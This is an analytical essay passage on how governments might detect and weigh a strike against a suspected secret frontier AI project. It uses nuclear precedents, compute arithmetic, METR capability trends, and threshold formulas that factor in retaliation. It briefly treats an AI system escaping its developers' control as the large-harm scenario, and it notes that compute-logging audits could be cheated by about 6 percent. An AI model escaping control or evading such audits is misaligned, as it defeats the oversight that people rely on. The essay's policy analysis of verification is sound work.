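Finding a data centre would not reveal what its chips were doing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three of the leading American developers, together had only about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A building full of AI chips is therefore weak evidence of an attempt to build the most advanced AI. The chips' owner may also not be their user. Anthropic, for example, rents some of its computing power from Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

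### Overestimating the size of a training run

Outsiders have misjudged even companies that sell their models to the public. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had typically overestimated how much computing power it used for training. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

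A data centre could do 10²⁶ operations in three months without being "hyperscale". If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the work would take about 32,000 chips. Colossus was expected to draw about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. At that rate, 32,000 chips would need about 48 megawatts, just below the 50 to 100 megawatts at which FAS starts to call a data centre hyperscale.

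This weakens Webster's argument that a secret project would want an enormous campus, but it also makes a failed search for one less reassuring. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one user called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

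A whole project also needs far more computing than one training run. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for generating training data. A project with only a small data centre might be able to repeat a known method, but it would struggle to overtake everyone else.

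Stolen technical data could mislead a foreign government too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better, but the measure leaves out what the model learns in later stages. 机器之心 reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on an index of general ability, compared with 149 for o3. A spy who saw only the loss figures would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

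Good access does not remove all doubt either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic when it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

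### Investigation time and AI progress

The UN inspections in Iraq in 2002 and 2003 lasted 110 days, or about 3.6 months. AI capabilities can change a good deal in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in skilled human working time, was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If the trend continued, models that could do 27-hour tasks at the start of an investigation as long as the one in Iraq could do 54-hour tasks by the end.

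American agencies thought Iraq would need at least five years to make material for a bomb, and the same 3.6 months was only about 6 percent of that time. A government investigating an AI project has much more reason to worry that its findings will be out of date by the time it has them.

But the doubling time is not a breakout time, because nobody knows what length of task, if any, would give a state a decisive advantage. One doubling might change very little, or it might provide that advantage. The trend also describes the best public models, and a secret project might be ahead of them or far behind.

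METR's tasks are mostly in software, and progress is less impressive where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. A state trying to automate AI research would need the kind of judgement required to design useful tests, as well as good programming.

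A suspected developer can also give investigators more time by pausing its work. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. He has also proposed that developers wait some days before using a newly trained model to speed up their own research. Six weeks is much shorter than the inspections in Iraq, but a pause that outsiders could verify would let them investigate without falling further behind.

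### Where the nuclear cases stop being a guide

In 1981 and 2007 Israel could point to the reactor's start-up as the moment when bombing would become much more dangerous. A data centre has no such moment, because training an AI system does not produce radioactive waste. An attacker might still lose its chance, for instance if the developer copied a finished model to other sites. But outsiders would probably not know when that had happened, so a government that gave a firm deadline for a strike would need to explain how it arrived at the date.

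Copying also reduces what an attack can achieve. After the Osirak raid, Iraq still had its scientists and its French fuel, but it had lost a reactor it could not easily replace. A trained model is a file, and its developers can keep copies anywhere. Bombing the data centre would destroy expensive chips and interrupt the work, but the developers could continue on other chips with everything they had learned. This lowers *s*, the share of the harm that an attack averts, in the threshold formula. *s* would be larger if the attack came early in a training run that only one site could support.

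Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, but China does. Let R be the expected harm from retaliation, which the attacker suffers whether or not its suspicion was right. The threshold then becomes

p > (F + R) / (F + sM).

Suppose that F = 20 and M = 80, as before, and that a war with a nuclear-armed target would do 600 units of harm.

| Chance that the attack starts such a war | Threshold if the attack ends the danger | Threshold if it averts half the harm |
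|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 33% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 80% | Never worthwhile |
| 15% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

The chance of war depends partly on what the target really is. If Webster's suspicion about the Beijing complex is wrong, the most likely explanation is that the site is China's wartime command centre. Of the innocent explanations, this one would make a mistake most dangerous, because Chinese leaders could easily take the attack as the start of an attempt to destroy them or their control over their nuclear weapons.

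### The case for acting on weaker evidence

Someone who wanted to act early could begin with METR's findings at Anthropic, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with AI research, and saw no bottleneck to its continuing. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, with AI building better AI on its own, less than a year away.

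If that is right, a government that waits for proof may get it only when it is too late to act. The harm could also be far greater than that of a single nuclear bomb, because a system that escaped its developers' control might threaten everyone. If M is 800 instead of 80, the threshold for an attack that ends the danger falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent, even with a 5 percent chance of war, and the original 10 percent suspicion would be enough. The Iraq case doesn't refute this. The invasion was a mistake partly because the estimated probability was wrong, and a correct low probability can still justify action when the harm is large enough.

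The argument depends heavily on the attack working. If, because of copying and rebuilding, the attack averted only a twentieth of the harm, the threshold would go back up to 83 percent. M must also be the expected harm from this particular project, not the worst case.

METR's findings also concern an American company that gave evaluators access. They are a reason to expect more harm from any very advanced project, but they are not evidence that there is one in a Beijing bunker. The Bush administration blurred this distinction when it used the horror of a nuclear attack to support doubtful claims that Iraq had a nuclear programme.

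The case is much stronger for measures that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Suppose, ignoring retaliation, that tighter controls on chip sales would do 1 unit of harm to an innocent country and avert 8 of the original 80 units from a real project. They would be worthwhile if the probability that the suspicion is right were above about 11 percent, so one weak sign could justify them. Closer satellite coverage or a private diplomatic question could be justified at even lower probabilities.

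### Preparing before there is a suspect

Governments could make a mistake like the one about Iraq less likely by adopting several practices before they suspect a particular project. Analysts could state separately how likely they think a project is and how much evidence they have, which would avoid the confusion over "low confidence" at al-Kibar. For the Beijing complex, they might write that the chance of a project is below 10 percent, and that this estimate rests on the general features of the site, with no sign of computing equipment.

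Intelligence agencies could record dissent beside the judgement it concerns, rather than in an annex as in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. The most important disagreements about an AI project may come from engineers who run data centres, because they would know whether an unusual cooling system is suspicious or was just chosen to save money.

Governments could also tell a red team to argue that the Beijing complex is only a command centre, much as the CIA used a red team to test its assessment of the Syrian reactor in 2007. Before anyone looks at new pictures, each side should write down what it expects them to show, so that neither can explain away a surprise. Both sides should have evidence from more than one source.

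Agreeing on access in advance would probably help most, because it would give investigators better evidence than satellite pictures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心. METR's experience shows one difficulty. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR was allowed to tell readers this.

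Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work so that auditors can check how much goes into making AI more capable. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Even that error could hide a lot of work. For a company with a million H100 chips, it would equal the work of 60,000 chips, which could do 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. The audit would also miss any undeclared data centre, as inspectors missed Iraq's secret plants before 1991.

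These are plans for companies that cooperate, and they give no government access to a rival's military sites. The United States and China would have to negotiate that access themselves, and each would worry that the other's inspectors were spies. An agreement would be useful even if one side later broke it, because refusing inspectors would then be stronger evidence of a dangerous project. Suppose a state with a dangerous secret project would refuse inspectors 90 percent of the time. Without an agreement, a state without such a project might refuse 80 percent of the time to protect ordinary secrets, so a refusal would raise the estimated chance of a dangerous project only from 10 percent to 11 percent. If an agreement protected ordinary secrets well enough that a state without such a project would refuse only 10 percent of the time, a refusal would raise that chance from 10 percent to 50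 percent.
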